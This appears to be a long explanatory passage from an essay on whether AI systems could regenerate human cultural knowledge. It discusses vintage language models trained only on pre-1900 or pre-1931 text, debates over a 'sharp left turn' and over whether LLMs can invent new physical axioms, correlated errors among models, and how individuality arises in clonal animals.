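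Silver and Hassabis suggested in 2017 that methods like AlphaGo Zero's might help with other structured problems, such as working out how proteins fold. DeepMind later predicted the shapes of proteins very successfully with a program called AlphaFold, but AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over several decades. Its success shows how much computation can add to a large stock of observations.

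David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI is approaching the limits of what it can learn from human data. They expect future systems to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

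Silver and Sutton's essay supports a different claim from the one about compute because, as they note, experience brings in new observations. They suggest that a system that had learned only from the thinking of 5,000 years ago might explain physical events by spirits, and one that had learned only from the thinking of 300 years ago might use Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by testing ideas against the world, and a machine would have to do the same.

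A learner that can act in the world could therefore regenerate empirical knowledge as well as derivable knowledge. It might work much faster than people did, for instance by running thousands of experiments at once, but it would still have to wait for diseases to develop and trees to grow. It could recover the words of Latin only from a record or surviving traces.

### Short lives and separate brains

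People may rely so heavily on culture partly because they have limits that machines do not share. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, describes three. A person has well under a million hours in which to learn, has only one brain with a fixed amount of computing power, and cannot copy what is in that brain directly into another.

Griffiths presents culture as the way people solve problems that exceed these limits. Writing keeps what people learned available after they die, and division of labour lets specialists gain more experience in one field than they could if they worked in every field. Teaching makes better use of a learner's limited time. Machines can avoid some of these limits. The language model GPT-3, for example, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths compares to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can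 also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

Some cultural knowledge exists in its present form only because brains are small. Computers have shown that 20 moves are enough to solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but listing the shortest solutions takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use around 50 moves, following methods that fit in a booklet. A machine that could store the table would not need to rediscover those methods.

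Griffiths also compares culture to a method of calculation that spreads work over many processors. Suppose that 50 people believe theory A and 50 believe theory B. They observe something that has a probability of 0.8 if A is true and 0.2 if B is true. If the next generation chooses whom to learn from in proportion to how probable each person's theory made the observation, 80 people will believe A and 20 will believe B. After a second observation like the first, the split will be about 94 to 6. A single learner who starts out undecided and uses Bayes' rule gets the same figures, but no one in this population has to do that calculation.

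One powerful machine could replace this part of what culture does by applying Bayes' rule itself, but it would still need the two observations. If engineers copied its conclusions into the next machine, that machine would have an inheritance too, even if it had never learned anything from a person.

### Whether culture opened a channel

Quintin Pope's estimate that culture could advance about 100,000 times faster than genes comes from his 2023 response to people who expect a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that outpaces methods for keeping it safe. They often cite human evolution as a precedent, since human abilities grew slowly for millions of years and then very quickly.

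Pope thinks the jump in human capability had a cause that will not recur in AI. In most species, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes carry over. Once humans could pass on even a little of what they learned, knowledge began to build up. On this account, the jump came from passing knowledge between generations and required no sudden improvement in the brain. AI models already learn from the text that people have accumulated, so Pope concludes that AI developers have no comparable untapped source of gains.

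AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit disputes this history. He points out that animals already had many ways to pass things on besides genes, such as imitation, teaching by parents, and lasting changes to their surroundings, like beavers' dams. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. Kulveit takes this as a sign that animals had already evolved substantial machinery for learning by watching. If transmission alone was so valuable, he finds it surprising that the opportunity went unused for so long. But monkeys rarely imitate new actions, so it is unclear how much knowledge these neurons help pass on.

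Kulveit instead proposes that culture started a second evolutionary search, which ran on many brains at once and produced discoveries such as fire and specialised work. This search could take off when ideas began to spread faster than people forgot them, much as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. If 100 people know a technique, a 10% fall each generation leaves about 12 who know it after 20 generations, while 10% growth leaves about 670. A small improvement in learning could therefore have had a very large effect.

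Kulveit also warns against inferring causes from what people are like today. Modern children are exceptionally good at learning from others, but this ability may be a result of thousands of generations of living with culture rather than what started it.

Another participant in the debate replied that without symbolic language, none of the animals' channels could carry much general knowledge about the world. Kulveit answered that this would support his side, because language is the kind of innovation that can appear abruptly and make many other things possible. The archaeological evidence does not settle the matter, because although technology accumulated very slowly for hundreds of thousands of years, a process only just past its threshold would also grow slowly at first.

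The critics also doubt that AI has already gained all it can from such a channel. Kulveit noted that if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4, the leading model at the time, it would not remember the idea in the next conversation. Developers have since given many assistants stored notes, but these don't lastingly change what the model has learned. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that AI systems that improve AI research would resemble people who find better ways to teach other people, the process Pope credits with the human jump.

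Pope accepts that AI could advance quickly if it contributed to its own development or sought out better training data. But he expects limits to how far a system can improve its data without new experiments, and doubts that it could master a new field without gathering observations from it. Another of his critics suggested that once a system passed some threshold of understanding, everything already on the internet might become much more useful to it. That could make progress sudden, but it would still depend on what people had written down.

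## Tests on language models that lack later knowledge

Vintage models have read nothing written after their cutoff date, so researchers can test whether they work out what people discovered later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a demanding version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Zhang (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Developers would train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915 and which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

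This would test only part of the premise about regeneration, because the model would still inherit everything up to 1911, including calculus and the measurements of Mercury's orbit.

A cheaper method is to prompt a modern model to ignore later knowledge. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells a model to use only what was public before a certain year and to assume it never learned anything later. But *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such prompts do not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when it is connected to the question only by cause and effect. For example, a model told to answer as if it were 1928 might advise people to sell their shares without mentioning the 1929 crash. Researchers who need to rule out later knowledge therefore have to train a model from scratch.

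A fuller proposal from 2026, the Einstein test, would also let the system request experiments. Developers would submit their system before a committee of experts chose a historical discovery and assembled the knowledge that preceded it. The testers would explain the unsolved problem while trying not to hint at which facts later proved crucial. They would supply the result of any experiment the system requested, as long as scientists of the period had that result or could have obtained it. To pass, the system would have to produce a theory equivalent to or better than the historical one.

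### A model from before 1900

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. It has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. To test whether it could come up with quantum mechanics and relativity, Hla described physical observations in prompts and asked the model to explain them.

One prompt concerned the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. Brighter light knocks out more electrons but not faster ones, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. Einstein proposed in 1905 that light delivers its energy in separate packets. According to Zhang, one output from Hla's model described light as breaking up into a great many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's proposal. The model also had partial success with gravity when Hla gave it Einstein's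 elevator thought experiment. In that experiment, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space sees dropped objects fall to the floor, just as they would on earth.

Most of the answers failed. The model wrote plausible sentences about physics, but it usually imitated old books without connecting the observations. Hla also used a modern language model in training and to judge the answers. A judge that has been trained on texts about photons may reward phrases that resemble the modern theory, and the vintage model can then learn to favour them even though it was never trained on a modern text. The judge may also credit a vague sentence with more than it contains. Hla, too, doubted how much the partial successes show.

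### A model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a larger vintage model, with 13 billion parameters. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they built a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of compute, but trained it on web pages.

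On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Removing the many questions that would have made no sense to anyone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models did similarly well on understanding language and handling numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from the subjects that old texts cover and from badly scanned pages.

The team found that models trained on old texts that conventional software had transcribed from scans learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but it sometimes inserts modern facts, which would spoil the experiment.

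The most unusual test was in computer programming, since talkie's texts predate digital computers. The researchers showed vintage models a few short Python programs and asked for new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern ones, though larger vintage models did slightly better. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the researchers gave talkie a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. Talkie copied the original and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

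Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It might, but a model making small random changes would also try swapping one sign early in its 100 attempts. Either way, the test is better evidence of learning than of invention, because the examples gave the model a small piece of later culture to learn from.

### Leaks

The vintage model talkie has some later knowledge, which such models are supposed to lack. It can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A smaller version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his laws. Such facts get into the training data when a library has the wrong date for a book, or when an old book has a new introduction or footnotes. The team had built a filter to remove anachronistic documents, but it missed some.

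Another vintage model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff in 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests it and similar models with questions about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. If a model can recall an event from after its cutoff, later text has leaked into its training data. Even a correct answer about an earlier event may come from a later book that mentions it. A modern model helped select the events, so the test favours ones that are still well known.

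Tests like this can detect leaks of later knowledge, but they cannot rule out the leaks that matter. A few facts about the United Nations would do little harm to a test of physics, but one editor's footnote on relativity in a reprinted textbook could invalidate it. A set of 2,344 questions about famous events might not detect that footnote.

Later knowledge can also enter when a model is trained to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues avoided modern chat transcripts and trained talkie first on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but they then used Anthropic's Claude models to rate its answers and chat with it. After this training, the smaller version of talkie wrote in numbered lists like those on modern websites. The team hopes eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

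### What a failure would show

Talkie's training text is about one-sixtieth the size of Llama 3's, and Hla's is about one seven-hundredth. A model that fails to find relativity may simply be too weak to do physics. *Chronologic* (2026) tests how well models represent the past. The basic version of talkie did best when the test measured the probability each model assigned to authentic period answers. But when models had to answer knowledge questions, the conversational version of talkie scored about 23 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash about 98.

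Lack of text cannot be the whole explanation, though. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read fewer than 3 billion words in 60 years, so Einstein had read far less than either vintage model. He learned much more from what he read, and he chose it well. Talkie's text, by contrast, is mostly in English, while many of the papers that led to relativity and quantum theory were in German. Hla's page for *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a slightly later cutoff, lists only digitised books and newspapers as its training text.

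These models also cannot carry out experiments. This matters little for general relativity, which Einstein developed without doing any experiments himself. It would matter much more for a discovery such as penicillin, which depended on an observation nobody had yet made.

Nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to discover general relativity, even though they had human brains, training in physics and access to the literature. A model could therefore fail this test and still have considerable ability. A failure would mean more if the model had first solved ordinary physics problems of the period, because its creators could then rule out simple incompetence.

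Larger models should make failures more informative. In April 2026 Levine and colleagues were training a model comparable to GPT-3 and hoped to release it that summer. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest vintage models.

### What a success would show

A success would be hard to interpret if the prompt supplied part of the reasoning. Text from before 1900 does not contain the whole puzzle of the photoelectric effect, because Philipp Lenard reported only in 1902 that brighter light does not release faster electrons. The prompt for a pre-1900 model therefore has to describe the puzzle. That description also identifies which of the thousands of odd results in physics deserves an explanation, a choice Einstein had to make for himself. Including the elevator in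 a prompt gives an even larger hint, because imagining it was a large part of Einstein's achievement.

A model can also produce a good answer by luck. Suppose that a model has no insight, but one in 200 of its answers resembles the right theory. Someone who collects 1,000 answers will find about five good ones, and the chance of finding at least one is over 99%. The insight then comes from the person who picks them out. An answer that contains a calculation would be much more convincing than a suggestive sentence. For instance, a model is unlikely to derive by accident the 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's motion that Newton's theory left unexplained.

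### The argument that language models cannot jump

Some researchers think today's language models would fail such tests however large they were. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind makes the case in *LLMs can't jump* (2026), which takes its title from a diagram that Einstein drew for a friend. In the diagram, an intuitive jump leads from experience to axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory, and logic then leads from the axioms to their consequences. The argument runs roughly as follows:

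1. To invent a theory such as general relativity, someone has to come up with new axioms.
2. Induction, or finding patterns in data, could not have supplied them, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly.
3. Deduction could not have supplied them either, because deduction starts from axioms.
4. Einstein must therefore have used abduction, which means inventing an explanation for something puzzling.
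5. His abduction depended on imagining physical experiences, such as falling from a roof and feeling no weight.
6. Language models work only with words and have no physical experience to connect them to.
7. Current language models therefore cannot make the jump.

Zahavy gives deduction a large role. He writes that a modern language model that started from Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive general relativity, and might have avoided the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. It might also notice that existing theories contradict each other. But Zahavy thinks that to invent the assumptions, the model would need a simulated world in which it could intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of Einstein's elevator.

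The second premise is true of the data but overlooks another kind of error, a contradiction between theories. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light. Physicists could therefore tell that something was wrong even though the planets were almost exactly where Newton's theory predicted. A system that searched for inconsistencies as well as bad predictions would have had a problem to work on. Zahavy replies, fairly, that finding an error is different from finding the fix, but this means that the lack of data is not enough by itself to support the argument.

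Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues found some support for Zahavy's doubts about induction. As Zhang recounts, they gave a model data on many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law. The model produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong. This shows that a system can learn from orbits without learning the law that governs them, although this model had learned from orbits and not from books on physics.

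Most of Zahavy's critics attack the premise about physical experience. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, point to Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of

*E* = *hν*

where *ν* is the frequency of the radiation and *h* is a constant. They argue that Planck was responding to a contradiction on paper, since classical physics implied that a hot object gives off infinite energy, and that he did not need to imagine any bodily sensation.

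Their example supports their point, but their history is partly a textbook legend. Planck was responding to new measurements that disagreed with the formula he had been defending. He found a formula that fitted them, then looked for assumptions that would produce it. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) group his early formula with Kepler's laws, as equations that fitted the data without explaining them. Planck's case therefore shows that a physicist can reach a new axiom without simulating an experience, but he had much more help from data than Einstein did.

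Balani and Panda also report a reply to Zahavy by Zheng-Xin, who notes that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations largely by deduction, starting from special relativity and quantum field theory. So there is more than one way to reach the theory, but quantum field theory did not exist in 1911, and Feynman already knew the result he was working towards.

In *Abduction Without a Body?*, Farmer (2026) accepts that people with bodies created the concepts and diagrams of science, but argues that a reasoner without a body can use them. On this view, culture can pass on the benefits of physical experience. Farmer describes a model that saw a diagram from research on gravitational waves and proposed that its central mathematics was equivalent to a method astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies. The model then checked the match. Farmer says that one such case can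 refute a claim of impossibility but cannot establish a general ability. The model was also connecting two finished theories, whereas Einstein had to create one.

In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested a narrower question, whether models can abandon the obvious answer when it breaks the rules. They gave models puzzles with a missing part. In the simplest one, a single item leads into a hidden set and a single item comes out, so the natural guess is that the set also has one member. The added rules allow at most three members and require an operation that rearranges the set, keeps the member that the first item leads to in place, and puts everything back when done twice. The only solution is a set of three in which one member stays still and the other two swap places.

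Without the extra rules, three leading models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials. With the rules, they gave the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials. These models can therefore invent a structure that differs from their usual guess. But Shi and colleagues supplied the rules and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that Zahavy's argument is about coming up with the rules.

Current AI systems can probably perform abduction in the broad sense. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) notes that the AI system Co-Scientist has proposed hypotheses whose predictions laboratories later confirmed. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, which Mullainathan regards as a real conceptual advance, though one that combined ideas already in the literature. Zahavy's claim is easier to defend if it covers only the axioms of new physical theories. Shalyt and colleagues divide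 discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and they list AI examples of the first two but only a question mark for the third. They think AI still lacks the skill of asking the right questions and inventing principles to guide the answers, which may not require a body.

A vintage model could test Zahavy's claim, but it would need an earlier cutoff than the one Hassabis suggested. Einstein had already published the idea that acceleration and gravity are equivalent in a 1907 review. A model trained on the German physics journals up to 1911 would therefore start with the axiom that Zahavy thinks it could not invent. It would still have to make the move to curved space and time, as Einstein did in 1912. To test whether a model could reach the equivalence idea itself, researchers would have to end its training data before the review appeared and avoid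 mentioning elevators in the prompt.

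## Where diversity comes from when the machinery is shared

Einstein had the same kind of brain as other physicists in 1911 and had read many of the same papers, but he worried about a problem that most of them ignored. If people are born with much the same learning machinery, something else must explain much of the variety in the problems they think about.

Minds can differ in what they know, how they approach a problem, and which errors they make. These differences do not always occur together. Two sailors with charts of different coasts know different things, but if the same engraver drew both charts a mile too far east, both sailors will make the same mistake. Two doctors who approach a diagnosis differently will both miss a disease that neither has heard of.

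### What a thousand judges are worth

Suppose that many people guess the weight of an ox and someone averages their guesses. Each person's error has variance V. The correlation between any two people's errors is r, which is 0 if one person's error gives no clue to another's and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The average of N guesses then has an error variance of

V × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

The average of M independent guesses would have an error variance of V/M. Setting the two equal shows how many independent judges the group is worth:

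M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

A thousand judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are therefore about as accurate as two independent ones. If V is 100 and r is 0.5, half of the variance comes from something that misleads all the judges, such as the ox's thick coat. Averaging 1,000 guesses reduces the individual half from 50 to 0.05, but the shared half stays at 50. Averaging two independent guesses also gives a variance of 50, since 100/2 is 50. A group of any size is never more accurate than 1/r independent judges.

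Diversity among judges improves their average guess only if it reduces the error they share. If each of the 1,000 judges added a random error with a variance of 100 to their guess, r would fall to 0.25, and the formula would give four independent judges instead of two. But each judge would be less accurate, and the error variance of the average would rise slightly, from 50.05 to 50.15.

The formula assumes equally accurate judges who give numerical estimates. Yes-or-no votes need different mathematics, but shared errors limit them too. Shared errors also limit discovery. In Papineau's example of 20 animals that each have a 10% chance of discovering a skill, the chance that at least one discovers it is 88% if their attempts are independent, but stays at 10% if they all try the same thing.

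### Identical animals that grow apart

In 2013 Julia Freund and colleagues tested how much animals come to differ when they share both their genes and their home. They put 40 young female mice from an inbred strain into one large enclosure with several levels, nesting boxes and connecting tubes. Each mouse had a radio tag, and 20 antennas tracked the mice for three months, according to Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*. The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure, so a mouse that ran about a lot but stayed near one nest scored low.

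The researchers divided the three months into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's scores. By the end, the variance of these totals was 22 times what it was after the first period. Much of this increase could come simply from adding up the scores. If every mouse had kept the same score throughout, the differences between the totals would have grown fourfold and the variance 16-fold. The mice did diverge, but perhaps much less than the 22-fold figure suggests. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids this problem by giving each of 38 mice a new score for every block of 21 nights, and it also reports growing differences. Some of its mice kept exploring widely for all 12 weeks, while others gradually explored less.

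In Freund's experiment, the mice that explored more widely also had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory and navigation. Exploration accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons, but the correlation does not show which caused the other. In *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018) compared 40 mice living in an enriched environment with 40 in standard cages and found that the enriched mice varied more in only some traits.

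Small accidents can grow into lasting differences if each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. In a simple model, each mouse has a bag containing one red ball and one blue ball. Every night it draws a ball, goes upstairs if the ball is red and downstairs if it is blue, and then puts the ball back with another of the same colour. After ten nights, every number of trips upstairs from zero to ten is equally likely. If the mice tossed coins instead, about a quarter of them would go upstairs exactly five times, and one in a thousand would never go upstairs. The mice with bags all start alike and follow the same rule, but they end up with very different habits.

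Each of Freund's mice had to deal with 39 others, so their experiences differed. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017) removed that source of difference. They used the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose daughters are clones of their mother. Some newborns went straight into separate compartments of a bare tank, while others first spent 7 or 28 days in a group of four. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each one alone in a round arena four times and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

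Even among the fish isolated from birth, consistent differences between individuals accounted for about 30% of the variation. Time spent with other fish did not increase this share. The researchers later corrected the data because they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish. The error affected the sizes used to adjust the analysis, but not the measurements of swimming. The Leibniz Association's *Clonal fish may spawn differently* describes a later study in which individual clonal fish also differed consistently in the number and size of their offspring.

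Individuality therefore cannot come only from different companions and surroundings. Chance events during development probably contribute, as they do in identical twins. But Bierbach and colleagues do not rule out tiny differences in experience. For example, the sponge walls between compartments let water through, so some fish may have smelled their neighbours more than others did. Rules like the one for the bags could make such differences grow.

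Both experiments measured movement, so they provide little evidence about knowledge or errors. But an animal that explores more will come across different things and may learn different things as a result.

### How far culture changes what people see

Culture clearly gives people different knowledge, but it is harder to establish whether it also changes basic processes such as vision. The most famous disputed case is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length have arrowheads at both ends. The line whose arrowheads point inwards, with their fins spreading away from the line, looks longer than the one whose arrowheads point outwards.

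In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer. The illusion was strong among college students in Evanston, Illinois, but almost absent among San foragers in the Kalahari. Segall's team suggested that people who grow up among rectangular rooms and boxes learn to see the arrowheads as corners. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan called the illusion "a kind of culturally evolved by-product" and used these results to argue that psychologists rely too heavily on Western subjects.

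Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that this is almost certainly false. Many animals seem to see the illusion. Guppies that had learned to swim to the longer of two lines for food preferred the line that looks longer to people, even though they had grown up in a transparent tank with only gravel and plants. The pattern that might teach someone the illusion also exists in nature. In 2005, Catherine Howe and Dale Purves used a laser scanner to measure distances in outdoor scenes. They found that shapes matching the longer-looking figure tended to come from physically longer things, and that this tendency was no stronger in scenes with buildings than in scenes without them.

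Blindfolded people and people blind from birth also experience the illusion when they run a finger over raised lines. In 2015 Tapan Gandhi and colleagues tested nine Indian children, aged 8 to 16, soon after surgery removed the dense cataracts they had been born with. In every version of the figure, all nine chose the line that looks longer to other people. If they were guessing, the chance that all nine would choose it on a single version was 1 in 512. Henrich and colleagues object that the sample is tiny, the measure is crude, and the children may have seen more when they were younger. But the children surely saw less through their cataracts than the San see every day.

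This is strong evidence that culture does not create the illusion, but it leaves open whether culture makes it stronger or weaker. The old field studies cannot settle that question. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that the Urali and Sholaga, who lived in the Indian jungle, experienced the illusion more strongly than English people did. In Segall's own data, miners in South Africa were among the least affected, although they worked in a man-made environment. Segall's team also excluded more than half of the participants in some groups for answering inconsistently or for always giving the answer that fits the illusion. If they had included everyone, the Zulu results would have been closer to the Western ones.

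Recent experiments with other figures give clearer evidence of cultural differences. The Coffer illusion is a striped pattern that can be seen as rows of sunken rectangular panels or as circles. According to *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion*, 97% of participants from the United States and Britain saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first. Among Himba people from traditional villages in Namibia, where huts tend to be round, 96% saw only circles or saw circles first.

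More detailed figures suggest that many of the villagers could see both shapes. According to blue News (2025), 48% of them saw only circles and fewer than 2% saw only rectangles, so about half saw circles first and then rectangles. The two groups therefore differed greatly in which shape they noticed first, but less in which shapes they could see.

The same researchers also tested other illusions. *Visual illusions reveal wide range of cross-cultural differences in visual perception* reports that rural Namibians often did not see effects that were obvious to British and American participants, and vice versa. Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, take this as evidence against Amir and Firestone's view that cultural experience plays only a limited role in perception.

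Villagers and Westerners differ in much more than architecture, including schooling and familiarity with printed pictures. Kroupin and colleagues also tested people in a Namibian town, which helps separate the effects of town life from other differences between the countries. Literacy may not matter, since a study described in PsyPost's *Carefully controlled study finds visual illusions are not affected by literacy* matched participants for social and economic background and found no sign that literacy affected how they saw 22 illusions.

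Amir and Firestone could be right that culture has little effect on the Müller-Lyer illusion, which guppies share, and culture could still have a large effect on how people see an ambiguous picture, where the brain has to choose between two good interpretations. If so, people from different cultures will make different mistakes about some things, and on those questions a mixed group will be equivalent to more independent judges than a group from one culture.

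### Similar answers from different models

Language models could differ in the same three ways as people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how varied the models' answers are. They had each of more than 70 models answer 100 open-ended requests from real users, 50 times per request. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest score.

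For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity between the model's own answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar to one another, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

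These scores mean little without a suitable comparison. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two descriptions of an iPhone case will score far higher. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares answers that express different ideas in response to the same request. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained.

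Schaeffer's team also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, and no other image appeared in more than 18.4%. The team measured variety as the effective number of images, which would be 3 if the answers used three images equally often. It was 6.2 across all the answers, but many of the rarer images came from models that gave several metaphors in one answer. Among answers with a single metaphor, it was only 1.9.

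Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Different prompts reliably produced more varied answers, so the models could produce alternatives but usually did not. The biggest gap in both studies is that neither gave people the same task. If 750 people each wrote a metaphor about time, many might choose a river too.

A metaphor has no correct answer, so similar metaphors are not shared errors. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models that chose wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

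The largest and most accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. This suggests that a panel of the best models is equivalent to fewer independent judges than it has members. But the questions may explain part of the agreement. People and models are both more likely to choose some wrong answers than others. A test's answer key may also contain a few mistakes, and if excellent models are marked wrong only on those questions, they will all seem to make the same errors.

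### What makes the models alike

Models might resemble one another because they learn from the same text, have similar architectures (neural network designs), or go through similar post-training. In post-training, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it to give answers that people or other models rate highly.

Similar architecture alone probably doesn't explain the resemblance between models. Four training runs of the chess program AlphaZero had the same design, but they split evenly between two replies in one opening. In Kim's study, models with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the strongest models made similar errors even when their architectures differed. The comparison is limited because nearly all leading language models are variants of one design, the transformer, and a completely different design might make different mistakes.

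Post-training can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose a model initially compares time to a river 40% of the time and to a thief, a healer and a weaver 20% of the time each. If post-training raises each probability to the fourth power and then rescales them to total 100%, the river's share rises to 84%. Learners who always pick the likelier language have a similar effect on languages. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues found that training models on human preferences made their answers less varied than training them on example answers alone.

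But post-training of this kind only makes each model favour what it already preferred. Different models can end up with the same favourite only if they acquired similar preferences from their training text or from the people and models that rated their answers. Shared text is a likely source, because developers train nearly all models on the web. Many developers also use text written by other models, which can pass on those models' habits. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but leave the cause open, since companies keep the details of their training private.

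Levine and colleagues, who trained the vintage model talkie, suggest that training on different sources may produce very different kinds of model. They ask how much of what researchers think they know about language models is really about the web. Because talkie and its modern twin share an architecture, any difference between them must come mainly from their training text. The twins know different things, but nobody has yet shown whether they approach problems differently or make different errors. For a panel of judges, those differences would matter more than differences in knowledge.

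Post-training could easily undo such differences. The smaller version of Talkie, for example, picked up the modern habit of writing in lists from a modern judge. Researchers could separate the effects of training text and post-training by comparing old and modern models before and after the same post-training. If the models' errors were much less correlated before post-training than those of two web-trained models, and became more alike afterwards, both text and post-training would be responsible for the similarity among modern models.

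Genetically identical mice can develop differently because experience changes each mouse's brain. Copies of a language model usually have the same fixed weights, so even a million conversations do not make the models themselves different. Notes and instructions can make the copies behave differently, but they all share any error in the weights.

### Keeping groups partly apart

A group can also lose diversity it already has, because people copy whoever is doing best. In 2016 Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd compared groups of the same size in a computer-based experiment. In some groups everyone could learn from everyone else, while the others were only partially connected. The partially connected groups kept a greater variety of solutions and developed complex solutions that no fully connected group produced.

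An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that early fishing nets bring in 10 fish a day and early traps bring in 8. Nets can improve to 15 and traps to 14, and using an improved net and an improved trap together brings in 40. If everyone can see everyone else's catch, the trappers soon switch to nets, and the group gets stuck at 15. If the trappers live in another valley, they keep improving their traps, and the two groups can combine their inventions when they meet.

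Separation can also cause groups to lose skills, however. In Henrich's model, 800 learners were enough to keep improving the easier skill, but two completely isolated groups of 400 would both lose it. Groups therefore need enough contact to replace lost skills but not so much that everyone follows the same early success.

Something similar seems to hold for machines. *TerraLingua* (2026) cites work in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partially connected. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) point out in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that the best arrangement also depends on the task.

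Separation preserves differences but does not guarantee that any will arise. If both valleys contained copies of a model that always started with nets, neither would invent traps. A little randomness in their choices would help, but only if traps were sometimes among the options the model generated.

### Societies of agents

Some researchers hope that interacting AI agents will develop a culture of their own. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues argue that the main limit on AI progress is shifting from absorbing existing data to generating new data. A learner in a small, unchanging world soon repeats the same actions and stops learning. Other agents can keep changing that world, much as faster cheetahs favour faster gazelles, which in turn favour faster cheetahs. Imitation alone doesn't produce new behaviour, because a behaviour has to exist before anyone can copy it. Competition can also stop producing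 new behaviour, as in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss and skilled players eventually settle on a small set of strategies.

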